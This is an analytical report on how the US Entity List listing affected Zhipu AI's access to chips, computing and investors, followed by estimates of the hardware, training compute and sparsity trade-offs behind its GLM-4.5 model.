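Zhipu responded on 15 January, as soon as BIS announced the decision. In a statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in Chinese and English, the company strongly opposed the listing and said the decision lacked a factual basis. It did not say whether it had ever worked for the Chinese military. Neither side gave evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the accusation.

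Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state are much better documented. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) treated the listing as a sign that the company's closeness to the government both helps and hurts it. The prospectus for Zhipu's Hong Kong share offering, dated 30 December 2025, details its public funding. In December 2024, a month before Zhipu was added to the Entity List, three funds backed by local governments in Beijing and Tianjin supplied 1.75 billion of the 1.92 billion yuan it raised. Ten days after the addition, Zhuhai Huafa, a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, agreed to buy 100 million yuan of notes convertible into shares, and in March it agreed to buy 400 million more. Zhipu also had private and foreign backers, including Tencent, Meituan, Ant Group and Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

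Zhipu's customers are also mixed. Its prospectus reports more than 8,000 institutional customers and says it mainly serves businesses, public bodies and individual users. In 2024 Zhipu earned 84.5 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers or private clouds, which suits organisations with sensitive data. It was also helping to build national and municipal AI platforms in China and Southeast Asia. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, Zhipu leads an alliance with ten Southeast Asian countries and ten others in China's Belt and Road programme to build AI infrastructure under national control.

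CGTN also noted with some pride that OpenAI had named Zhipu a major rival in 2025. OpenAI's post, *Chinese Progress at the Front*, appeared that June and was less flattering than this suggests. It described regular contact between Zhipu's leaders and Chinese Communist Party officials, and an effort to establish Chinese AI systems in developing countries before Western companies could establish theirs. It put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion, which looks too high because the funding rounds in the prospectus total only about $1.15 billion from all investors, state and private. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting Zhipu as an arm of the state, because the two companies compete for the same foreign customers.

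None of this shows that Zhipu did military work. A public body that buys a language model may be a ministry or a school district, and local governments in China invest in many technology companies. The committee may still have given these ties weight, because its legal test includes the risk of future involvement.

### What the listing added to the country-wide controls

The phrase "subject to the EAR" covers far more than advanced chips. It covers nearly everything of US origin, including office laptops and other ordinary goods that most buyers in China can import without a licence. It also covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content or are the direct product of certain US technology or software.

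| Item | Unlisted company in China | Listed Zhipu company |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H800 | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H20, January to April 2025 | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H20, from August 2025 | Licence, which Washington had promised to grant | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H200, from January 2026 | Licence, case by case | Licence, presumption of denial |
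| Ordinary US-made server | Usually no licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Proprietary US software | Usually no licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Published open-source code | No licence | No licence |

The listing therefore made the most difference when the country-wide rules were loosest. Other Chinese companies could buy H20s for three months after Zhipu lost access. Between April and July 2025 nobody in China could get the chip without a licence, so Zhipu was hardly worse off than its competitors. Zhipu's disadvantage returned when the Trump administration promised licences for the H20, and it grew with the H200, because BIS applies its policy for a listed company on top of the general one. Several large Chinese internet companies eventually received H200s, but Zhipu had little chance of a licence for any.

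The H20 row needs a qualification because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and US rules do not automatically cover a chip below the country-wide thresholds when it is shipped from there to China. Whether they apply depends on the chip's US content, the technology used to make it and whether it passes through the United States. A "Footnote 4" designation would extend the licence requirement to many foreign-made products for advanced computing, but Zhipu's entries in the Federal Register do not include one. They cite only section 744.11, the general basis for the list, although Geopolitechs wrote that BIS had given Zhipu the designation.

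Few sellers would want to test this point in court, because exporters are strictly liable for violations and the government can punish even an honest mistake. According to Zhipu's prospectus, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was the greater of $374,474 and twice the value of the transaction, and criminal penalties went up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Buyers are also liable if they cause or solicit a violation. Nvidia depends on BIS for all its licences to sell to China, so it had a strong reason to refuse an order from Zhipu even if the law was unclear.

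### Chips already owned, open-source code and rented computing

The rule restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, but not the use of equipment a company had already lawfully acquired. Zhipu could therefore keep training models on any A100s, A800s or H20s it already had. Keeping them running is harder because American replacement parts need a licence. Buying a second-hand H20 from another Chinese company also needs a licence if the chip is subject to US rules, since the sale is a transfer within China, but BIS has few means of detecting such sales.

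The export rules don't cover published software, so Zhipu can download PyTorch and most other tools for building language models as freely as anyone else. The status of Nvidia's CUDA is less certain. It is free to download, but much of it is not open source and Nvidia limits redistribution. Supplying a new version to a listed company probably requires a licence, although this would be hard to enforce against anonymous downloads.

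The largest gap in the restrictions was rented computing. BIS had long treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export of the machine, so the owner of a data centre could usually let a listed company run programs there. The law was less clear about a customer that reserves a whole cluster for months. A licence is required when a listed company is the purchaser, consignee or end-user in a transaction, and a customer with exclusive use of a cluster looks rather like its end-user. BIS added another uncertainty in May 2025, when it warned that a provider may need a licence to let companies headquartered in China train AI models if it knows that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Military modernisation, the ground for Zhipu's listing, is broader than either, but a cautious provider might not rely on the difference.

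A change in how Zhipu obtained computing power fits these incentives. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that Zhipu mainly leased computing equipment in 2024 and mainly bought computing as a service in 2025. Its capital expenditure, which in these accounts includes leased equipment, fell from 462 million to 75 million yuan. Under a lease, the supplier hands equipment over to Zhipu, which would count as a transfer to a company on the Entity List, while a service supplier keeps the equipment and sells only its use. Zhipu attributes the change to the growth of its business and its need for flexibility, and doesn't mention the Entity List. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

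Zhipu knew it might lose the option of renting chips. It warned investors in its prospectus that Washington might restrict cloud services for Chinese companies, and cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025. BIS imposed the restriction in its November 2026 rule on remote access, less than eleven months after the prospectus. The rule covers Zhipu because of where it is headquartered, so it would apply even if the committee removed the company from the Entity List. The remote-use condition on H200 licences also makes it harder for Zhipu to rent those chips from a Chinese cloud company.

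### Subsidiaries that are not on the list

The ten Entity List entries omit two subsidiaries, Beijing Knowledge Xingyao and Tianjin Knowledge Atlas, that the prospectus says contributed materially to Zhipu's results. Zhipu set them up in September and October 2024, a few months before the ten entries were added, to provide services based on its models.

Zhipu's lawyers rely on published BIS guidance that a listed company's subsidiaries, parents and sister companies are legally distinct from it, so its restrictions do not automatically apply to them. On this reading, an unlisted subsidiary in China or abroad could buy an ordinary American server for its own business, but not an H100, because the country-wide controls also apply to it, even abroad. It also could not buy the server on its parent's behalf, because the parent would then be the end-user. The case is less clear if the parent's engineers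 train a model on a subsidiary's machines, because BIS could argue that the parent is the real user. Zhipu says it applies its export compliance measures to the entire group "in abundance of caution".

BIS tried to close this gap in 2025. On 29 September it issued the Affiliates Rule, which Baker McKenzie's *Entity List* calls a major shift in US policy. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule counts indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. It would have covered any subsidiary, in any country, in which Zhipu holds at least half the shares. But BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Since November 2026, the status of Zhipu's unlisted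 subsidiaries has depended on whether BIS let the suspension lapse.

### Zhipu's spending after the listing

Besides disputing the facts, Zhipu said in its January 2025 statement that the listing would have no substantial effect on its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large models from end to end. That argument concerns algorithms and engineering skill. The statement does not mention chips, and a company that knows how to build a model can still lack the hardware to train it.

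Zhipu gave investors a very different account in its prospectus, where it called itself "highly dependent" on computing resources from third parties and warned that export controls could affect the price and supply of their services. It said it might have to pay premium prices or fail to find an adequate replacement in time, and that its export compliance measures might not be sufficient. A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so these warnings do not show that the Entity List placement had done any damage, but they do contradict the idea that Zhipu's own technology protected it.

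Zhipu's accounts are better evidence because they list separately the fees it paid for computing services used in research and development, which includes model training. The figure for the second half of 2024 is the full-year figure minus the first-half figure.

| Period | Computing fees in R&D (million yuan) | Share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14.6 | 17.3% |
| 2023 | 311.7 | 58.9% |
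| January to June 2024 | 603.2 | 70.2% |
| July to December 2024 | 949.6 | 71.1% |
| January to June 2025 | 1,145.1 | 71.8% |

In the first six months after the listing, Zhipu spent 1,145 million yuan on computing for research, 90 percent more than a year earlier and 21 percent more than in the preceding half-year. At an assumed price of 15 yuan (about $2) per chip-hour, that would pay for about 76 million chip-hours, or some 17,500 H800-class chips running around the clock for those six months. GLM-130B's training run used roughly one-seventieth as many chip-hours, on slower A100s. The real number depends on which chips Zhipu rented and what it paid, but the listing did not stop it from obtaining computing power on a large scale.

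Growth may have slowed afterwards. Total research and development spending was 1,595 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and, by subtraction from the annual figure, 1,586 million in the second. Share-based pay across the company rose by about 240 million yuan between the two halves. If much of that went to researchers, spending on computing for research was probably flat or falling. Over the same period, Zhipu's cost of sales, which includes computing for customers, rose from about 95 million to about 332 million yuan. Zhipu may have been shifting chips from research to serving, struggling to find more of them, or saving money before its stock market listing. We can't tell which from these totals.

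Research and development spending then picked up again, rising 36.6 percent year on year to about 2.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while revenue grew fivefold to 954 million, Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters. By then Zhipu was openly short of computing power. Knowledge Atlas Technology told shareholders in its 2025 results that demand had exceeded supply since February 2026, and that it had raised the price of access to its models by 83 percent since the end of that year. It blamed a surge in the use of AI agents and did not mention the Entity List. Other companies felt the shortage too, but Zhipu was less able than they were to relieve it with American chips.

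"No substantial effect" describes 2025 fairly well. Zhipu kept training models, spent more on computing than ever and more than doubled its revenue. The accounts cannot show what it would have done without the listing. It may have paid more per chip-hour or rented less suitable chips than it wanted, and either would appear in the accounts only as higher spending.

Zhipu has put more effort into domestic hardware. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) described reports in July 2026 that the company had completed a one-gigawatt computing centre using only Chinese chips. The Standard's *Zhipu AI explores custom chips tailored for its GLM models* reports that Zhipu was also in early talks about a processor designed for its own models, a project that could take more than two years. It links the talks to surging demand and to the difficulty Chinese laboratories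 have in buying Nvidia's best chips. That difficulty comes mostly from the country-wide controls, so Zhipu would have had good reason to look for domestic chips even without the listing.

### Investors

The listing's clearest documented effect was to limit who could invest in Zhipu. A separate US rule, in force since January 2025, governs American investment in Chinese technology. Based on Zhipu's business alone, the rule would only have required American investors to notify the government. Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, the rule instead barred them from buying its shares before public trading began, with some exceptions. Zhipu therefore excluded them from its Hong Kong share offering. The ban does not cover publicly traded shares, so Americans have been able to buy the stock since it began trading.

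Zhipu found enough money elsewhere. Its initial public offering raised about HK$5 billion ($640 million), and in July 2026 it sought around $4 billion more, as The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* reported. Those shares were priced at about fourteen times the original offer price. While Zhipu was still private, the ban may have made it more reliant on Chinese state funds, but those funds had already supplied most of its December 2024 round.

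### The listing in late 2026

Zhipu was still on the Entity List when it published its prospectus in December 2025, and no removal or legal challenge had become public by early December 2026. Zhipu changed its registered name to Knowledge Atlas Technology in March 2025, but this did not affect the listing because the original entry already included Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology as an alias.

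A listed company can ask the committee to reconsider. The notice that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear and mining organisations after such a review, but BIS justified their removal by citing closer cooperation between the United States and India. Zhipu may have made a request privately. To be removed, it would need every department on the committee to agree, including Defense, which would have to accept that the company no longer posed a military risk. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review, leaving mainly constitutional claims.

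## What hardware trained GLM-4.5, and how much compute did it take?

Zhipu has not disclosed which chips it used to train GLM-4.5. Indirect evidence points to Nvidia GPUs, most likely Hopper chips such as the H800 or H20, but it can't show which ones or how many. Compute is much better known, because Zhipu published the two numbers that mostly determine it. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 14 times as much as GLM-130B.

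### What Zhipu stopped publishing

GLM-130B's developers published the type and number of their servers, the dates of the training run, the utilisation they reached and the training logs. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), published in August, gives the new model's dimensions, learning rates, batch sizes and token count, but does not state the chip, cluster size or training time.

The team does not explain the omission. By then Zhipu had been on the Entity List for seven months, and naming American chips could have drawn attention to whoever supplied them or rented them out. But many AI developers treat their hardware as a trade secret, and Zhipu has also withheld details about Chinese chips. Even when it later said that GLM-5.3 Flash ran on Chinese hardware, it did not name the chipmaker, as Alderson noted in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*.

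The omission is still some evidence that GLM-4.5 was not trained on Chinese chips. The group had advertised GLM-130B's support for Ascend, Hygon and Sunway chips based only on test runs. When Zhipu trained an image model on Ascend chips in January 2026, it announced this prominently. If it had trained its flagship model on Chinese chips in 2025, it would have had good reason to say so.

### Clues in the software

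The GLM-4.5 paper describes the software for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which the model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Megatron, Nvidia's library for training large models, updates the weights, and a serving program called SGLang generates the answers. The paper refers to "GPUs" throughout, for example when it explains how to keep them from sitting idle.

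The word "GPU" is only weak evidence of Nvidia hardware. It probably rules out Huawei's NPUs, but some Chinese designers, such as Moore Threads, also call their chips GPUs. *BaGuaLu-2*, by Zhai and colleagues, also mentions GPUs without naming the vendor. The use of Megatron is slightly better evidence because its developers wrote it for Nvidia's CUDA. But Huawei has adapted it for its Ascend chips, so a team could use Megatron without any Nvidia chips.

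The number formats further narrow the list of likely chips. During reinforcement learning, the GLM-4.5 Team trained in BF16 but converted the weights to FP8 to generate answers, which it reports raised throughput significantly. Of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could buy openly for large-scale training, the H800 and H20 have FP8 circuits, while the A100 and A800 do not. An A100 can store weights in FP8 and convert them before each calculation, which saves memory traffic but does not speed up the arithmetic.

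Huawei's 910B and 910C lacked FP8 circuits in mid-2025. A few other Chinese chips had them, including Moore Threads' newest GPU and, according to Chinese press reports, recent Cambricon processors, but there is no sign that Zhipu had thousands of either. The use of FP8 is therefore fairly good evidence that Hopper chips generated the answers in reinforcement learning. It is little help in identifying the pretraining hardware, which could have been a different cluster, even one of A800s.

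### Configurations that Zhipu published for users

Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* model card, the page where users download the weights, lists hardware that has run the model, all of it from Nvidia. It lists H100s and H200s for serving, and 128 H20s for fine-tuning (further training on a user's own examples) and for reinforcement learning.

The H20 entry is the most specific clue, since Nvidia made that chip only for China. Someone had the training code working on 128 H20s by the time of the release or soon after. It may have been Alibaba's engineers rather than Zhipu, because the test used Swift, a fine-tuning tool from Alibaba's ModelScope platform. The cluster was also far too small for pretraining, which would take more than 18 years on 128 H20s running at 40 percent of their peak.

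The Tsinghua laboratory, which publishes its code under the name THUDM, describes another configuration in *GLM-4.5 with 64xH100*. This is a guide to reinforcement learning with Slime, the framework that Zhipu used for GLM-4.5. The configuration splits the model across all 64 chips and relies on DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek wrote for Hopper GPUs.

Training a model with 355 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter takes 5.7 terabytes of memory, but 64 H100s have only 5.1. The guide therefore moves the optimiser's data into the servers' ordinary memory, which is slower. This makes sense for outsiders who want to use as few chips as possible, but a company with thousands of chips would have less need for it. So although the guide is good evidence that the code works on Hopper chips, it does little to show that Zhipu owned H100s.

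Such recipes reveal little about the company's own machines. THUDM's later guide, *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*, recommends 256 H100s for a model from 2026, but the H100 is simply the chip that foreign users are most likely to have. In July of that year, Zhipu was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, besides its new data centre of Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026).

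### What Zhipu's managers and outside analysts add

Zhipu's managers have talked more about the quantity of chips than their type. Zixuan Li, a product director, told the podcast host Stephen Hsu in August 2025 that Meta had more GPUs for experiments. He called 2024 a very hard year for Zhipu, partly because DeepSeek had both money and GPUs. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, Li said that bigger companies such as ByteDance could explore more because they had more GPUs.

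In *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, translated by Geopolitechs, chief executive Zhang Peng conceded that Zhipu could not match the big platforms' spending on computing. He did not name the chips used for training. His remarks are good evidence that Zhipu felt short of computing power compared with its largest competitors, but not that export controls were the cause, since a startup with little money would feel the same under any export rules.

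Chinese cities may have provided some of the computing. In the paper's acknowledgements, the team thanks Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu for their support. Local governments in China often subsidise computing centres, but funds from several of these cities had also invested in Zhipu, so the team may be thanking them for money. The acknowledgement doesn't help identify the chips.

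The most careful outside analysis of Zhipu's spending on computing comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert training compute into dollars using the speed of an H800. They assume this chip for every model in their sample, including those of MiniMax, another Chinese company. Their analysis is therefore useful for estimating costs but adds no evidence about which hardware Zhipu used, although it is sometimes mistaken for a finding that Zhipu trained on H800s.

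### Pretraining compute

GLM-4.5 activates 32 billion parameters per token, and the team trained it on 23 trillion tokens. The compute formula therefore gives:

6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion = 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

GLM-4.5 does a quarter as much arithmetic per token as GLM-130B, so the whole increase in training compute comes from using almost 58 times as much data. According to the company's announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the first 15 trillion tokens were general text and the next 7 trillion were code and reasoning. The remaining trillion or so were used in what Zhipu calls mid-training, on longer texts such as whole code repositories.

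The smaller GLM-4.5-Air activates 12 billion parameters. Li said that the two models used similar data. If GLM-4.5-Air was also trained on 23 trillion tokens, it would have taken another 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total for both models to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How many chips that would take

The table converts the 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP into chip-hours for four chips Zhipu could plausibly have used. The last column assumes that pretraining took 90 days, which fits the little that is known about the schedule. GLM-4.5 uses an optimiser setting that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, published in February 2025. If Zhipu took the setting from Moonshot, pretraining began no earlier than that month. Zhipu released the model on 28 July.

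| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours (millions) | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 40% | 3.1 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 40% | 9.8 | 4,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 320 | 30% | 12.8 | 5,900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 40% | 20.7 | 9,600 |

The 30 percent figure for Ascend comes from Huawei, which reported it in May 2025 for its own large MoE model, Pangu Ultra MoE, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers know these chips better than Zhipu's do, so Zhipu might have achieved a lower figure.

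For the H800, 40 percent utilization is probably optimistic. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on H800s in 2.66 million chip-hours, averaging about 343 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per chip, even though it did much of the work in the faster FP8 format. At DeepSeek's speed, GLM-4.5 would have taken 3.6 million chip-hours. At the 26 percent that GLM-130B averaged over its whole run, it would have taken 4.8 million. Denain and Wu assume between 15 and 35 percent, which gives 3.5 to 8.3 million chip-hours. The H20 may reach more than 40 percent because its arithmetic is slower, but even at 60 percent, training on H20s would have taken almost 14 million chip-hours.

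Zhipu could have afforded any of these. At the 15 yuan per chip-hour assumed earlier, 3.1 million H800-hours cost about 47 million yuan, or 4 percent of its spending on computing for research in the first half of 2025. At the same hourly price, the H20 run would cost 311 million yuan, or 27 percent of that spending, and H20s should be cheaper to rent. So we can't infer from the budget which chip Zhipu used. Coordinating nearly 10,000 H20s for three months would have been much harder than coordinating 1,400 H800s, which makes the H800 the more natural choice for a company that could get either. Zhipu may also have used a mixture, pretraining on the faster chips and generating answers on H20s, which suit that task.

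### What the estimate leaves out

The formula ignores attention, but the model's published dimensions allow a rough estimate. GLM-4.5 has 93 layers with attention, counting one that predicts an extra token ahead. Each has 96 attention heads that work on vectors of 128 numbers, or 12,288 numbers in all. On average, a token looks back over half of the text sequence, so the extra training compute per token is roughly

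6 × sequence length × 12,288 × 93

Pretraining used sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that length, attention adds 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, about 15 percent on top of the 1.9 × 10¹¹ from the formula. In mid-training the team lengthened the sequences to 32,768 tokens and then to 131,072. At 32,768, attention takes more arithmetic than the rest of the model. If 22 trillion tokens were in sequences of 4,096 and 1 trillion in sequences of 32,768, attention adds about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

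The GLM-4.5 Team also leaves the output layer, which turns the final vector into a prediction, out of its parameter count. Including it adds about another 2 percent, bringing the total for pretraining and mid-training to about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifth more than the simple estimate. The chip-hours rise in proportion.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the team doesn't report how many answers the models generated. The longest answers ran to 64,000 tokens. Generating one takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, including attention, and training on it takes about three times that. The team would have needed about 8 million answers of that length to add even 10 percent to the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours would be larger than its share of FLOP, since chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.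 Zhipu also trained separate models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat before combining them into one, and each needed its own reinforcement learning.

Experiments probably cost much more than any of this. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs behind Zhipu's released models made up 12.3 percent of its spending on computing for research. The rest paid for smaller test runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and failed runs. Zhipu published a count of failed runs for GLM-130B but not for GLM-4.5.

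The true share may be even lower. Denain and Wu say they used spending from July 2024 to June 2025, but their total of $216 million matches the prospectus figure for calendar year 2024. The prospectus gives about $291 million for the period they name, which would lower the share to about 9 percent. Both estimates are very uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume the utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Their result still suggests that a chip shortage would have affected Zhipu's experiments at least as much as the final run. That fits Li's remark about Meta, which was about GPUs for experiments.

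### Comparison with other developers

The table applies the same formula to other models, using their developers' published token counts. It leaves out the compute for attention, which would raise the totals for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5 by about the same percentage. The increase for Kimi K2 would be about half that percentage because it has fewer attention heads.

| Model | Release | Activated parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (FLOP) |
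|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 | about 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | July 2025 | 32 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Zhipu used about a third more compute to pretrain GLM-4.5 than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, and almost 50% more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. GLM-4.5 is often described as a small, economical model, and it has about half as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and a third as many as Kimi K2. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business and far more money than Zhipu, used only slightly more compute for Qwen3-235B than Zhipu did for GLM-4.5.

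The gap to the largest American runs was much wider. Meta had used almost nine times as much compute a year earlier to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Most leading American developers no longer publish the numbers required for the formula. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which xAI released in the same month as GLM-4.5, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including very large-scale reinforcement learning, or about a hundred times as much as GLM-4.5.

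However, the compute used in a final training run is not a reliable measure of how many chips a company has. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its yearly spending on research computing was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research computing as Zhipu did.

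## What do GLM-4.5's size and sparsity save?

GLM-4.5's sparsity reduces the arithmetic it needs, and its modest total size reduces the memory. It is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 but also less sparse, so Zhipu saved more on memory than on arithmetic.

### What sparsity saves in training

Suppose Zhipu had trained a dense model with 355 billion parameters on the same 23 trillion tokens:

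6 × 355 billion × 23 trillion = 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the dense model would take 11 times the compute estimated for GLM-4.5, and almost 30 percent more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent of peak throughput, finishing in 90 days would take about 15,900 H800s, compared with 1,400 for GLM-4.5. At the 15 yuan per chip-hour assumed earlier, the run would cost about 516 million yuan, or 45 percent of what Zhipu spent on computing for research in the first half of 2025. The dense model would need as much memory for its parameters as GLM-4.5.

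GLM-4.5's total size has almost no effect on the arithmetic per token. If Zhipu had doubled the number of experts in each layer from 160 to 320 and still used eight per token, the model would have about 695 billion parameters. The only extra arithmetic would be in the routers, which would have to score twice as many experts. The routers have about 73 million parameters in all, so doubling them would add 0.2 percent to the arithmetic per token.

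Real models show the same pattern. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. GLM-4.5 needs about 220 billion, including attention, which is only 12 percent less than DeepSeek-V3 even though GLM-4.5 has 47 percent fewer parameters.

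The factor of 11 overstates the benefit of sparsity, because a dense model with 355 billion parameters would probably be better than GLM-4.5. A fairer comparison is with a dense model of the same quality. A crude, informal rule estimates that model's size as the geometric mean of GLM-4.5's total and activated parameters, which is √(355 × 32), or about 107 billion. A dense model of that size would need 3.3 times GLM-4.5's compute. Zhao and colleagues argue that MoE models match or beat dense ones with about a tenth of the computation. But they compare models from different developers, which also differ in data and training methods. Sparsity probably reduces GLM-4.5's compute several-fold.

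### Smaller than its rivals, but less sparse

The table uses the parameter counts in the *GLM-4.5* paper. The counts for the two GLM models leave out the word embeddings and the output layer, which would add less than 2 billion parameters to GLM-4.5.

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Activated parameters (billion) | Activated share | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
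| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 32 | 9.0% | 160 | 8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 12 | 11.3% | 128 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,043 | 32 | 3.1% | 384 | 8 |

GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 do about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but Kimi K2 stores nearly three times as many parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released three months before GLM-4.5, is also less sparse than Kimi K2, activating 22 of its 235 billion parameters, or 9.4 percent.

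A developer that wanted to save only arithmetic would have made GLM-4.5 sparser. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) measured the benefit of sparsity with small models that each activated eight experts but differed in their total number of experts. To reach the same prediction error, models with a ratio of total to activated experts of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as models with a ratio of 48. Models with ratios of 16 and 32 needed 1.39 and 1.15 times as much, respectively. Moonshot chose a ratio of 48 for Kimi K2.

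GLM-4.5's ratio is 20. Interpolating between Moonshot's results suggests that a model as sparse as Kimi K2 would have reached the same error with about 1.3 times less compute. That would have saved roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.7 million H800-hours. At 15 yuan per hour, the saving would be about 11 million yuan, around 1 percent of Zhipu's spending on research computing in the first half of 2025. This estimate is rough because Moonshot's experiments were much smaller than GLM-4.5 and used different data. But Zhipu probably gave up only a small saving in compute, while a model of Kimi K2's size would have needed three times the memory.

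Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), researchers at Amazon, reached a similar conclusion about the trade-off in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They fitted a formula for prediction error to MoE models with up to 79 billion total parameters. When only the amount of arithmetic was fixed, the predicted error kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the limit of the tested range, where a model activates 1.5 percent of its parameters.

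Sarkar and colleagues found a best level of sparsity only when they included the limits of an actual cluster. They calculated what four servers of Nvidia B200s could train in five days, allowing for memory, communication and the efficiency of each design. Models that activated less than about 4 percent of their parameters ran too inefficiently to complete the planned arithmetic in that time. The best design was less sparse and had a lower predicted error than the sparsest one. These percentages do not carry over to H800s or H20s, which have a different balance of arithmetic, memory and links between chips. But the study shows why a team might reasonably stop at activating 9 percent of a model's parameters, even if it was short of chips.

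Zhipu's own tests suggest that the smaller size did little harm. GLM-4.5 scored 64.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, close to the 65.8 percent that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2. However, the companies ran their tests separately, and GLM-4.5 can reason at length before it answers, which Kimi K2 was not trained to do. Zhipu also used almost 50 percent more compute for pretraining than Moonshot did, in exchange for a model that takes less memory to store.

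### What fits on one server

A standard server with eight H20s has 8 × 96 = 768 gigabytes of memory. In FP8, a model's weights take one gigabyte per billion parameters.

| Model | Weights in BF16 (GB) | Weights in FP8 (GB) | Memory left on eight H20s in FP8 (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 212 | 106 | 662 |
| GLM-4.5 | 710 | 355 | 413 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,342 | 671 | 97 |
| Kimi K2 | 2,086 | 1,043 | does not fit |

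GLM-4.5 is the largest of these models that leaves more than half of the server's memory free in FP8. It also fits in BF16, with only 58 gigabytes to spare. Kimi K2 needs either a second server or 4-bit weights, which would take about 520 gigabytes. GLM-130B's developers chose its size so that it would fit on one server, but the GLM-4.5 paper doesn't mention such a target.

The remaining memory determines how many users a server can handle at once. For every token in a conversation, the model stores some intermediate results, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Based on the model's published dimensions, GLM-4.5's cache takes about 190 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 25 gigabytes, so the remaining 413 gigabytes could hold sixteen of them.

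DeepSeek-V3 loses less from its larger size than the table suggests, because it compresses this cache. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so at 8 bits a conversation of the same length would take 4.6 gigabytes. The 97 gigabytes left over could hold twenty-one such conversations, but serving software also needs working memory. If that takes 60 gigabytes, GLM-4.5 still has room for fourteen conversations, while DeepSeek-V3 has room for only eight.

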